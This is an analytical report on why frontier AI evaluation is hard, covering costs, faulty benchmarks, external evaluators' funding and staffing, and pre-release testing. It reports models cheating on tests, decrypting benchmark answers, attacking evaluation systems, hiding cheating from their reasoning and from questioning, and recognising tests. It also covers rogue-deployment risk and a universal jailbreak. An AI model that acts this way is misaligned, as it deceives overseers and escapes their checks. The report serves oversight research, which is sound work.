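The obvious remedy for a saturated test is to write longer and harder tasks. METR was already doing so in late 2025, and its November 2026 update added more open-ended work and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also includes the claim that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

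METR's January note calls both writing tasks and timing people on them "super expensive". Timing one attempt at each of 50 16-hour tasks would cost roughly $120,000 at $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for skilled labour in another experiment, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reported. METR counts only successful attempts, so failed ones add to the cost without adding a measurement.

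| Illustrative assumptions for 50 tasks | Paid hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 16-hour tasks, one successful attempt each | 800 | $120,000 |
| 16-hour tasks, three successful attempts each | 2,400 | $360,000 |
| The same, if half of all attempts fail after 16 hours | 4,800 | $720,000 |
| The same failure rate, with 40-hour tasks | 12,000 | $1,800,000 |

The last figure is more than a third of the roughly $5 million that each of METR's three main research programmes could use in 2026, according to its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025). The delay may matter more than the money. Twenty contractors working 40 hours a week would need 15 weeks to complete 12,000 hours of work, and at the median pace in Epoch AI's record, the lead among frontier models would change about twice in that time.

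An evaluator pays once to measure how long humans take on a task, but pays for computing power and grading with every new model. In the experiment that used the $150 rate, METR let each AI agent spend up to $10,000 on computing and operating costs in a single run. At that limit, six attempts at each of 50 tasks would cost $3 million per model. Most tasks would cost far less, because that experiment involved training language models, which is unusually expensive, but even a tenth of the limit would bring the total to $300,000. OpenAI's figures for ordinary research use suggest that such sums are plausible. In October 2026, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices.

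Open-ended tasks also need expert graders, as Anthropic's biology trial did. If an expert spent two hours on each of those 300 attempts, grading one model would take 600 hours and cost $90,000 at the same rate. METR's November update included one such task, designing new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the models' results and judged none useful, which also suggests that developers can't yet rely on their models to write replacement tests.

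A new test also has to stay secret. METR runs its private tasks on open models only through providers that keep no copy of the data. Encrypting the answers to a published test offers limited protection. The Decoder reported that when Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a public test of web research, the model identified the benchmark from a question's odd structure, found a copy online and decrypted all 1,266 answers. Anthropic described this as the first documented case of a model identifying and solving a test in this way without being told beforehand which one it was taking.

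Cybersecurity tests that rely on unpublished software flaws can be expensive to build. A client asked EquiStamp, a company that builds evaluations, for a "hard mode" version of a popular benchmark in which models must exploit serious flaws of this kind. EquiStamp's head, Chris Canal, told Axios that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about the flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. He would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, 20 flaws, the number in OpenAI's rebuilt ExploitBench, would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of writing the tasks. Each flaw would also lose most of its value as a test once its discovery became public. One frontier developer told Canal not to worry, since its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would be cheaper, but it would mean testing the model on other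 people's software.

### Faulty tasks

Even expensive, secret tasks can be flawed. METR built its tasks with more care than most and deliberately favored quality over quantity, but when it revised its suite in January 2026, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed another 53, or 40% in total. Some of the changes only updated the estimate of how long a task takes a human. The others generally dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors, or tasks that a model could pass without doing the work.

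OpenAI found worse flaws in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems. Its February 2026 audit reported that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 82 problems, or about one in six of the full set. A competent programmer who had never seen the problems might therefore struggle to score much above 84%. A model that scored higher might be very good, or it might have memorized answers that the faulty tests accept. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability.

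Broken tasks distort comparisons most among the strongest models, because those models have already solved the working tasks. A two-point difference between two leading models may depend on which of them happened to pass a faulty test.

Refusals cause a different kind of error. SecureBio normally scores them as zero, which can make a cautious model look less capable than it is. It can correct for this by counting only the questions a model answers, but Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of one test on dangerous pathogens, and the few questions it did answer may not have been typical. GPT-5.5 was even harder to score because, on one protein-design task, it stated a refusal in every run and then often gave a partial solution anyway. SecureBio had to read the model's output to tell caution from inability, and three of its scientists also spent about 22 hours questioning the model by hand.

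### When the model cheats

METR defines cheating in its test suite as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had run on the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests used for scoring. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

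METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. On that basis, Sol's 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted cheating as success, the estimate rose above 270 hours. When it excluded the cheating attempts, it lost all its data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

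None of these options is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts can also skew the result, because models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, but it based that judgement on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

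Sol isn't an isolated case. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system. Every model it checked tried to cheat at least sometimes, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the computer they were running on. More capable models didn't cheat more often, so AISI suspects that training methods affect cheating more than ability does.

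In the most striking case, AISI had set up a test incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. A faulty task like this can produce misleading evidence about behaviour, since the model might never have gone that far on a solvable version.

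Evaluators can't easily detect cheating. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited, they didn't reliably admit it, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Models also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. AISI therefore used another language model to screen the records and had people review them. It treats its cheating rates as minimums because the screening model may miss cases.

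One of METR's time-horizon evaluations involves about 1,000 runs. METR says these should take about a day in theory, but repairs, checks for cheating and human review stretch this to at least one or two weeks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. At that rate, 1,000 runs would produce 141 cases of cheating, and having two people spend half an hour each on every case would take 141 person-hours. Reviewing runs that the software flagged by mistake would take more time. AISI warns that pressure to work quickly may make it hard to check results thoroughly enough to be confident in them.

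### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, causes the most trouble in tests of behaviour, where a model that behaves well because it suspects a test looks exactly like one that would behave well anyway. Cheating in a capability test, by contrast, usually leaves some trace in the model's actions.

Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of ordinary sessions but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 80% of the test scenarios, testers will see misbehaviour in 2% of them. If its successor suspects a test in 95%, they will see it in 0.5%. The published rate would fall by three quarters even though the successor misbehaves just as often with customers. This is the reason for caution about Mythos 5.2's lower rate of sandbox escapes.

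Evaluators have already lost results because models recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research said it couldn't test Claude Opus 4.6 properly, partly because the model was so aware of being tested, according to a forum post by Ivanov. METR also saw substantial awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. In one of Apollo's tests for deliberate underperformance, Sol tried to game the test. It was completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring in about 70% of the samples, Forkast reported. Although its strategy failed, Sol was still responding to a test it had imagined, so its behaviour there is a poor guide to what it would do in ordinary use.

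Testers can exclude runs in which a model says it might be in a test, but this shrinks the sample and works only if the model writes down its suspicions. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could control its written reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Testers can also make scenarios more realistic, with believable files, plausible delays and no obvious trap, but this takes time, and the next model may notice signs of a test that the last one missed.

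METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had caught it and shared the incidents, which suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If a later model showed far fewer problems, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that a conventional test before release can't show whether the model had improved or was hiding its misbehaviour, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

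### Internal and external evaluators

Hiring outsiders does little to solve these problems, because the problems come from the models and the tests. OpenAI's own staff also encountered the behaviour that spoiled METR's measurement, and the company's system card for GPT-5.6 acknowledges cases of the model "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", as R&D World reported. Anthropic's own staff were running BrowseComp when Claude decrypted the answers.

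Outside evaluators do have some advantages. They can keep their tasks private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them, whether deliberately or by accident. They can also spread the cost of writing tasks and timing humans on them across several companies' models, while a developer that builds its own suite bears the whole cost. METR has published time horizons for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and others on broadly the same tasks, which makes the results easier to compare.

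Outside testers can still fall behind for the same reasons as internal teams. METR warns that limited capacity may force it to publish results long after a release or to skip some models. A May 2026 version of its tracker listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models with no published time horizon.

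## The outside providers and how they have grown

Few organisations test frontier models from the outside, and most of them are small. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found only "a small number of specialized private evaluators", among them METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, plus a few government agencies. Most assessments then tested what models could do and did not examine the companies' own security and management. Demand later rose quickly. In October, CNBC (2026) described evaluators as having been a "relatively sleepy corner" of the AI industry two months earlier, before developers turned to them for help with a crisis of trust.

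### What the providers sell or publish

METR mostly publishes, and its largest product so far is the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report, along with private information about how staff used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the Frontier Risk Report's inputs as six benchmarks, a collection of incidents (some reported privately by the companies), and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going if the company made a serious effort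 to shut it down.

Several other nonprofits do related work. Redwood Research studies how people might lose control of AI systems, and joined METR in investigating the Hugging Face breach. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at the research nonprofit Transluce, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' industry group, according to NPR.

SecureBio publishes research and also has customers. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *2025 in Review* that the group licensed its biology tests to several frontier developers, measured how well human experts do on tests, checked the quality of other evaluations and carried out full assessments of models before release. It also gave developers training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics, which they used to filter what their models learn. The same few biologists can therefore help build a safeguard and later test the model that relies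 on it. This is efficient, but it makes SecureBio less of an outsider for that safeguard.

Commercial testers build or run evaluations for a fee. Vals AI writes benchmarks that measure how well models do the work of particular industries. EquiStamp builds custom tests for clients. Irregular specialises in security. The main consultancy among the outside providers is Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, is sending employees to work inside Anthropic.

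The public institutes, UK AISI and America's CAISI, run their own tests and also pay for tests by others. SecureBio has a research contract with CAISI and a share of another with the European AI Office. METR lists AISI among its financial supporters and earns a small part of its income by advising the European office. Some public money for evaluation therefore goes to private organisations, and a government that wants a second opinion on its own institute's findings may already fund the obvious candidate to provide it.

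*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a policy paper from Oxford, distinguishes tests that governments develop themselves, tests that governments develop with contractors, tests that third parties develop on grants, and tests that AI companies develop directly. According to the paper, the boundary between developing a test and conducting it can be blurred. SecureBio, for example, writes questions and licenses them to AI developers, who can then put them to their own models.

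No single provider covers everything. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a contributor argues that this needn't be a weakness, because the jobs require very different skills. Breaking into a company's systems to test its security establishes a fact, while judging the company's overall risk means weighing many facts, most of which the company itself will have reported. The contributor sees little benefit in having the people who do these jobs at the same organisation. I find this fairly convincing as a point about skills.

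 The cost falls on the developer, which has to find, brief and supervise several small organisations instead of one.

### Growth in money and staff

METR has the longest public record. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and started it alone. When TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* profiled the group in March 2024, it had 20 employees. It had about 35 in the summer of 2026, and CNBC reported that it had fewer than 50 full-time staff that October.

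| Provider | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| METR, staff | 20 in March 2024 | About 35 in summer 2026, fewer than 50 in October |
| METR, money | $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 | About $71 million in commitments over six months, announced August 2026 |
| Vals AI, staff | 8 at the start of 2026 | About 30 in October 2026 |
| SecureBio's AI team | Size at the start of 2025 not published | Three times as large by the end of 2025 |

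The two METR funding figures measure different things, so they don't show a fivefold rise. The first is one year's contributions, taken from a tax filing, and the second is a total of pledges that donors may pay over several years. For example, in October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced an earlier gift of about $17 million from a group of donors. That was more than METR's contributions for all of 2024, so some of the money presumably counted towards later years.

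Even so, METR is much richer than it expected. In late 2025 it was seeking about $15 million in total for its three main research programmes. If an employee costs $500,000 a year, $71 million would pay 50 people for nearly three years, before any spending on computing or contractors. But OpenAI's funding round of March 2026 raised $122 billion, about 1,700 times as much.

More money has not led to more reports on individual models. METR's *Featured Research* lists nine model evaluations published in 2025 and two in the first nine months of 2026. In those nine months METR also published five assessments of other kinds, including the Frontier Risk Report, two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and the Hugging Face investigation. This was partly a choice, because METR thinks that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is a more promising way to judge the risk of misalignment than testing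 one model on the day of its public release. Developers who want someone to test each release will have to look elsewhere for some of that work.

Vals AI grew faster than METR, almost quadrupling its staff in under a year, and announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. As a for-profit startup, it can raise money from investors who expect a return, which a nonprofit can't. Its growth adds less safety testing than you might expect from its headcount, because its benchmarks for industry-specific work mostly measure whether a model is useful.

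SecureBio's growth is harder to judge, because a team that triples could have gone from 5 people to 15 or from 20 to 60. Besides the licences and government contracts, it has a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving and several grants from what Mueller and Donoughe call the "Foundation Model Forum", presumably the developers' own Frontier Model Forum.

The prospects of the American institute, CAISI, changed quickly in mid-2026. In June a draft bill in Congress proposed giving it a formal legal basis and $100 million a year, though Transformer doubted that the bill would pass (*The best AI bill yet may not get far*). In July CAISI's head, Chris Fall, resigned three months into the job (Transformer, *DeepSeek’s boss just made the case for export controls*).

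An executive order had expanded the government's role by setting up a voluntary scheme for evaluating frontier models and giving officials early access. Then, in late June, the White House told OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* cites an Axios report that officials wanted the delay partly to finish building their testing framework. A shortage of testing capacity can therefore hold up a release even when the developer's own staff have finished testing.

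Observers disagree about whether money is the main problem. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money". Barnes says that METR can raise the money it needs but can't find the people. Her account of METR is credible because it is against her interest to tell donors that METR has enough money. But Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support for the field "unpredictable and insufficient", and a less well-known evaluator could easily have trouble with both money and hiring.

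### Who did the tests in 75 system cards

The best count of outside testing comes from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study at ICML, a machine-learning conference. It lists every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards and traces each one to the organisation that did it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal.

Developers did about 353 of the evaluations themselves, and outside evaluators did at most 166. The average card cited about seven evaluations, roughly two of them from outside. The study calls this outside layer "thin" and finds the same evaluators working with multiple developers. Some received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

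The evaluators' funding was also concentrated in a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Some concentration would appear by chance, and with so few evaluators it might look meaningful. The study therefore compared the actual funding pattern with random allocation and found the actual pattern significantly more concentrated.

Concentrated funding matters most when a funder withdraws. If one backer supports five of ten evaluators, losing it may force half the field to cut staff in the same year, whereas if each evaluator had a separate backer, the loss would hurt only one. Evaluators that share a backer might also avoid the same unpopular question without being told to. The study argues for a wider base of funders and more openness about who they are.

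### What the count cannot show

System cards contain what developers choose to put in them. They may omit tests by a government institute for dangers it can't discuss in public, or tests by a contractor that agreed to keep its findings private. Developers also leave out much of their own testing, so it isn't obvious whether the 68% is too high or too low.

The broad result is probably right. For outsiders to have done half the evaluations, developers would have had to omit about 187 outside evaluations, or two or three per card, while reporting every internal one. That seems very unlikely, given how many checkpoints and variants an internal team tests before a release. The exact percentage is less reliable, and the study is presented as a preliminary mapping.

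A count also gives every evaluation the same weight, whether it is an automated benchmark that runs overnight or an exercise in which specialists question a model by hand for days. Two outside evaluations in a card might be its most informative tests or a formality.

Licensed tests are also hard to classify. When a developer runs SecureBio's virology questions on its own model, an outsider has supplied the expertise, but the developer controls the elicitation and scoring, so the test could reasonably count as either internal or third-party. Mueller and Donoughe say that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in model cards or risk frameworks, so the choice could affect a fair number of entries.

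METR evaluated DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, and later a group of DeepSeek and Qwen models, without involvement from the Chinese companies that made them. Academic researchers test released models in the same way. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, which covers matters such as bias, privacy and environmental harm, drew on 186 release reports from developers and 248 third-party sources. Many outsiders evaluate these impacts, but developers report little about them. The two studies count different things, so their percentages are not comparable. Together they suggest that outsiders are scarcest before release, when their findings could still change the product.

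Funding is even harder to trace than tests. METR names more than a dozen supporters on its website but doesn't say how much each one gave, so a researcher can't tell how much METR depends on any of them. METR also doesn't count the free tokens it gets from developers as funding, although an evaluator without them would have to pay a large computing bill.

### Competition for the same people

Outside evaluators recruit from the same small group of researchers as the internal teams they are supposed to relieve. In August 2026, Business Insider reported that METR was struggling to hire despite offering salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* A longer Chinese account of the same report, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), reports Barnes saying she would ideally make the team many times larger.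 Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage already limited which questions METR could study, and that he would be very happy if the whole field grew tenfold.

METR's *Careers* page describes its salaries as competitive with those of the top AI companies, and the published numbers support this, so pay isn't the obstacle. In May 2026 OpenAI advertised for a safety researcher on its Preparedness team at $295,000 to $445,000, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*. METR's highest offer was about 13% above the top of that range, though it may have been for a more senior job.

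METR's president, Chris Painter, acknowledges that his staff get pay similar to the companies' but no equity. If a researcher could earn a salary of $400,000 at either METR or a developer, and the developer added $1 million in shares over four years, its offer would be worth $250,000 a year more, or $500,000 a year more if the company's value doubled. The gap is far wider for the most sought-after AI researchers. *The first big winners in the race to create AI superintelligence* (Kopytoff, 2025) describes pay packages worth many millions of dollars. METR could hardly close the gap by giving its staff shares in the companies it assesses, because that would create a conflict of interest.

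Hashim describes a similar drain from universities. Median pay for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics ranges from $80,000 to $124,000, and an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. He suspects that access to models attracts people even more than money does. A developer's staff can watch the most advanced models being trained, whereas an outside tester may see one for a few days before release. He worries that the outside experts best able to criticise AI companies will end up working for them.

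Some people do leave AI companies for outside evaluators. Barnes came from OpenAI, as did Tom Cunningham, an economist who joined METR in 2025. In spring 2026, METR also hired from leading PhD programmes and made some of its contractors employees. Painter expects that clear regulation would persuade more company staff to join, and that the field could then grow very quickly. He may be right, but hiring takes time from people who are already too busy. METR's process can include a coding test, take-home work, interviews and an in-person trial of about two days, all of which staff have to set and judge.

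METR's open-source software may expand testing capacity more than a handful of new employees would. METR has released Hawk, its system for running large numbers of evaluations, and at least one government unit uses it. Shared tools save each new evaluator months of engineering, but evaluators still need the judgement to interpret strange results, which is scarcer than engineering skill.

The shortage also weakens developers' promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's commitment to have third parties independently evaluate a model if the company decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, but only "when available and feasible". Under that wording, a developer that can't find an available evaluator hasn't broken its promise. The paper gave OpenAI 25% for its commitments on having outsiders replicate its evaluations. Hiring can have a similar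 effect. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says that the right mix of assessments depends partly on the developer's in-house expertise. A developer that recruits an evaluator's best virologist therefore gains a reason to use outsiders less, and the evaluator becomes less able to help the developer's rivals.

### Banks, hospitals and other deployers

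Companies that use AI built by others also need it tested, and they have even less chance of hiring a specialist. 金融界 reports that businesses, government agencies and religious groups have asked METR for help understanding and testing AI. METR had 35 people and was already short of staff to test frontier models, so it could not have taken on many of these requests.

A deployer can't rely on the developer's tests alone. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative about a model outside the settings where it was tested. A bank, for example, uses the model with its own instructions, customer records and software. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results vary for more and more reasons as testing moves from a model to a whole system, and then to several systems that interact.

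Developers also publish little about some of what deployers most need to know. A hospital, for example, needs to know whether a model treats groups of patients differently and whether it leaks their records. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* found that developers' reporting on such social impacts was sparse, often superficial, and in some areas declining.

The hospital might decide to do the testing itself. If it uses a model to draft discharge summaries and wants to be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% contain a serious error, it needs roughly 300 summaries in a row without one, by the same arithmetic that applies to refusals. If a doctor takes ten minutes to check each summary against the patient's notes, the test takes 50 hours. If the developer replaced the underlying model four times a year, the hospital would need 200 hours of doctors' time annually to test each version for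 this one use of AI, and more if it found errors and had to start again.

The hospital has doctors but probably nobody who knows how to choose a fair sample, or who would notice an automated grader passing bad summaries. Hiring a testing firm would provide those skills and reduce the hospital's work, but the firm doesn't have the doctors, so someone at the hospital with medical knowledge would still have to decide what counts as a serious error.

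This market suits commercial testers and consultancies better than METR. Many hospitals have similar problems, so a firm can write a test once and adapt it for the next client. Vals AI takes this approach with its benchmarks for particular industries. An engineer who can build a good test for a bank can probably build one for a frontier developer, but commercial work could prove more attractive than frontier testing because there are far more banks than frontier developers.

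### When a company buys its supplier

A provider can also stop being independent when another company buys it. The clearest precedent is Meta's 2025 deal with Scale AI, a company that supplied training data to several AI developers. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, went to lead Meta's new "superintelligence" unit. According to Odgers' *The AI Researcher Wars*, Google DeepMind and OpenAI then began cutting ties with Scale, and rival data suppliers such as Turing and Appen reported a sharp rise in demand. Odgers is a recruitment firm with an interest in dramatic stories about talent, but the reaction it describes is easy to understand, because few companies want a competitor's partner to see what they are working on.

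A testing firm bought by a developer would probably lose customers faster than Scale did. A supplier of training data learns something about a developer's plans, while an evaluator may handle an unreleased model and know how to get past its safeguards. If one of four developers bought an evaluator that served them all, the other three would have good reason to leave. The buyer would keep the evaluator's skills, but the evaluator's reports on the buyer's models would be internal testing. All four developers would have lost an independent tester, even if every employee stayed.

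Scale's customers could turn to Turing and Appen. A developer that lost its biology evaluator would have far fewer alternatives, because few people have the necessary knowledge and a replacement would need time to build and calibrate private tests.

Ownership by a company that doesn't build frontier models is less disruptive. Anthropic's rivals could still hire Faculty, for example, which Accenture owns. A security company that bought a testing firm could also keep serving every developer, but it might prefer to assign its new staff to products for its existing customers.

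Nonprofits have some protection from being acquired, because they have no shareholders who can sell them. A developer that wanted METR's abilities would have to hire its people one at a time. But METR has fewer than 50 staff, so losing a few would force it to drop a line of work.

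## How an external test before release runs

An outside evaluator has to work within the time and access the developer allows. SecureBio has published enough about its work on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to show how an engagement runs from contract to final report.

### Agreeing the terms

The developer and the evaluator first agree on what the evaluator will test. SecureBio looked at whether OpenAI's models could help someone misuse biology, and left hacking, deception and OpenAI's own security to others. Even within biology, it made no systematic attempt to jailbreak GPT-5.5, so it couldn't tell whether the safeguards would stop a highly motivated user.

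Developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts, according to Brundage and colleagues. The public rarely sees the terms, and developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Under its published *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*, SecureBio doesn't let developers train on any part of its tests and never accepts funding that depends on the results. It sometimes asks a company to cover the cost of an assessment and sometimes takes no money, and it discloses which. If the protections against harmful use of its tests are too weak, it can change the evaluation or decline to run it.

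The developer has an unreleased model to protect, and the evaluator has questions that become less useful if they leak. SecureBio keeps the solutions to its private tests from developers and gives them only summary scores, so they can't work out which tasks to train for. Its tests contain canary strings, which are distinctive pieces of text that make leaked copies easy to find. It also has a set of tasks that it shares with nobody. If a model does much better on the shared tasks than on the unshared ones, it has probably seen some of the shared ones in training.

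### Getting the right version of the model

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, which included six weekdays. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. SecureBio ran its benchmarks on the newer checkpoint and questioned both by hand.

With the filters off, SecureBio couldn't judge the safeguards that customers would get. One of its tests, BioTIER, has 542 prompts, some that a model should refuse and some that it should answer. GPT-5.5 refused fewer of the harmful prompts than GPT-5.4 had. But GPT-5.4 had been tested with its filters on, so SecureBio drew no conclusion about how well the released version of GPT-5.5 would refuse harmful prompts.

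For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio had several checkpoints, including one that OpenAI described as representative of the launch version. It also had a "railfree" variant of that checkpoint, which had no filters and showed no trained tendency to refuse. The railfree variant set a record on a DNA-screening task that the launch-representative checkpoint refused to do. If SecureBio had tested only the launch-representative checkpoint, it would have learned that the model refuses the task, but not what the model could do if someone got past the refusal.

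SecureBio tested Sol's full biological safeguards only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited set of trusted organisations. Sol correctly answered 99% of safe prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. The limited release reduced the danger, but a result like this is more useful before any release, when the developer can still fix the safeguards without changing a product already in use.

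Experts at Britain's AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that could get around the model's cybersecurity safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that external testers it had engaged had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. The institute couldn't properly test that version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI and those testers for confirmation that the flaw was fixed.

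### Running the tests

Much of the work is repeating the same tests. SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 four written tests of biological knowledge and ran each at least ten times. The Virology Capabilities Test alone has 322 questions, so it produced at least 3,220 answers. SecureBio also ran three practical tasks ten times each, including one in which the model writes code for a laboratory robot. Another nine tasks followed the steps of a protein-design project, from planning to choosing the best candidates, and GPT-5.5 got at least 20 attempts at each.

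On the practical tasks, GPT-5.5 reasoned well about biology but sometimes made simple programming errors, such as submitting a script with the wrong indentation. An evaluator who looked only at the final score might wrongly conclude that the model lacked biology knowledge. A developer could remove such errors with a small change to the model's tools, so a low score caused by them is poor evidence of safety.

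OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of Sol, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. Taking such advice is sensible because the developer knows the model best, but it also gives the developer some influence over the result. Alongside its main results, SecureBio published Sol's knowledge scores without Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The three scientists who questioned GPT-5.5 by hand had 36 years of laboratory experience between them. In one exchange that would have been difficult to reproduce in a benchmark, they gave the model a set of samples and a research aim, and it proposed experiments that largely matched a completed but unpublished follow-up study. Because the study was unpublished, the model could hardly have memorised the answer. The scientists also caught it misreading a paper and defending the mistake until they pointed it out. They could weaken some refusals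 by presenting a request as harmless, though they weren't making a concerted effort to do so.

### The developer's review and the report

Before publication, SecureBio sends its report to the developer, which can identify confidential business information for removal. The developer has no authority to remove a result for being unfavourable. If SecureBio removes anything, it states whether the removal materially affects its conclusions.

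SecureBio also withholds material it considers dangerous, after checking it against BioTIER or consulting academics, civil society groups and governments. Its GPT-5.5 report, for example, quotes the model's refusal to recommend a protein-design tool but replaces the purpose of the design with a placeholder. These omissions make sense, but without a transcript most readers can't check SecureBio's judgement about what the model gave away.

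When an evaluator publishes its results separately, the developer has a harder time quoting them selectively. A system card may give an outside evaluation only a paragraph, and NPR reported that details of how evaluators reached their results can be scant. SecureBio publishes its own report or statement when it considers public disclosure appropriate, and issues corrections if it finds errors or changes its mind.

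### AEF-1 and how far practice falls short

Many of these rules come from AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions for external evaluations. SecureBio and other members of the AI Evaluator Forum developed it together, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists METR staff among the contributors. Its conditions, as SecureBio presents them, fall into five groups:

- The evaluator has enough access and resources, including versions close to the one customers will get.
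- It keeps conflicts of interest to a minimum and discloses those that remain.
- It chooses its own methods and controls its analysis and public report.
- It describes its methods, its results, the versions it tested and the time it had.
- It protects dangerous information and trade secrets without hiding bad results.

SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 and Sol met most of these conditions fairly well. SecureBio had versions without filters, kept control of its methods and published its findings. Time was the weak point, especially with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with that model before release, NPR reported, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. It then received four, spread over six calendar days. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

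Four days may be enough to run existing tests. With four weeks, an evaluator can also write new ones, investigate odd results and test again after the developer fixes something. The extra time matters more with a model like Astra, whose abilities had gone beyond what some of the old tests could measure.

Other evaluators were short of time, as SecureBio was. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release. He expected the time shortage to get worse. Axios reported in July 2026 that researchers complained of having days instead of weeks, and of often having to share a single API endpoint, the connection through which their software reaches the model. The developer limited how much they could send through it, so they soon reached the cap and couldn't run large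 evaluations before release.

Evaluators can do little about this as long as access is voluntary. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators "have to stay on [the companies'] good side", and that this seemed to lead to short windows and limited access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator could refuse a four-day window, but then the model might be released with no outside biology test at all. AEF-1 makes this problem visible but doesn't solve it. SecureBio disclosed both the promised and the actual window, so readers know to treat its Astra results with more caution.

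### Why six days may not be enough

Long tasks can quickly fill a testing window. Suppose an evaluator has 100 tasks that each take the model eight hours. It wants to run each task five times and can run 20 at once. That comes to 100 × 5 × 8 = 4,000 hours of model time, or 200 hours on the clock, while a six-day window has only 144 hours.

| Illustrative case | Model time | Runs at once | Time on the clock |
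|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, five runs each | 4,000 hours | 20 | 200 hours |
| The same tasks on two versions of the model | 8,000 hours | 20 | 400 hours |
| One version, with half the capacity going to another tester | 4,000 hours | 10 | 400 hours |
| One version, three runs of each task | 2,400 hours | 20 | 120 hours |

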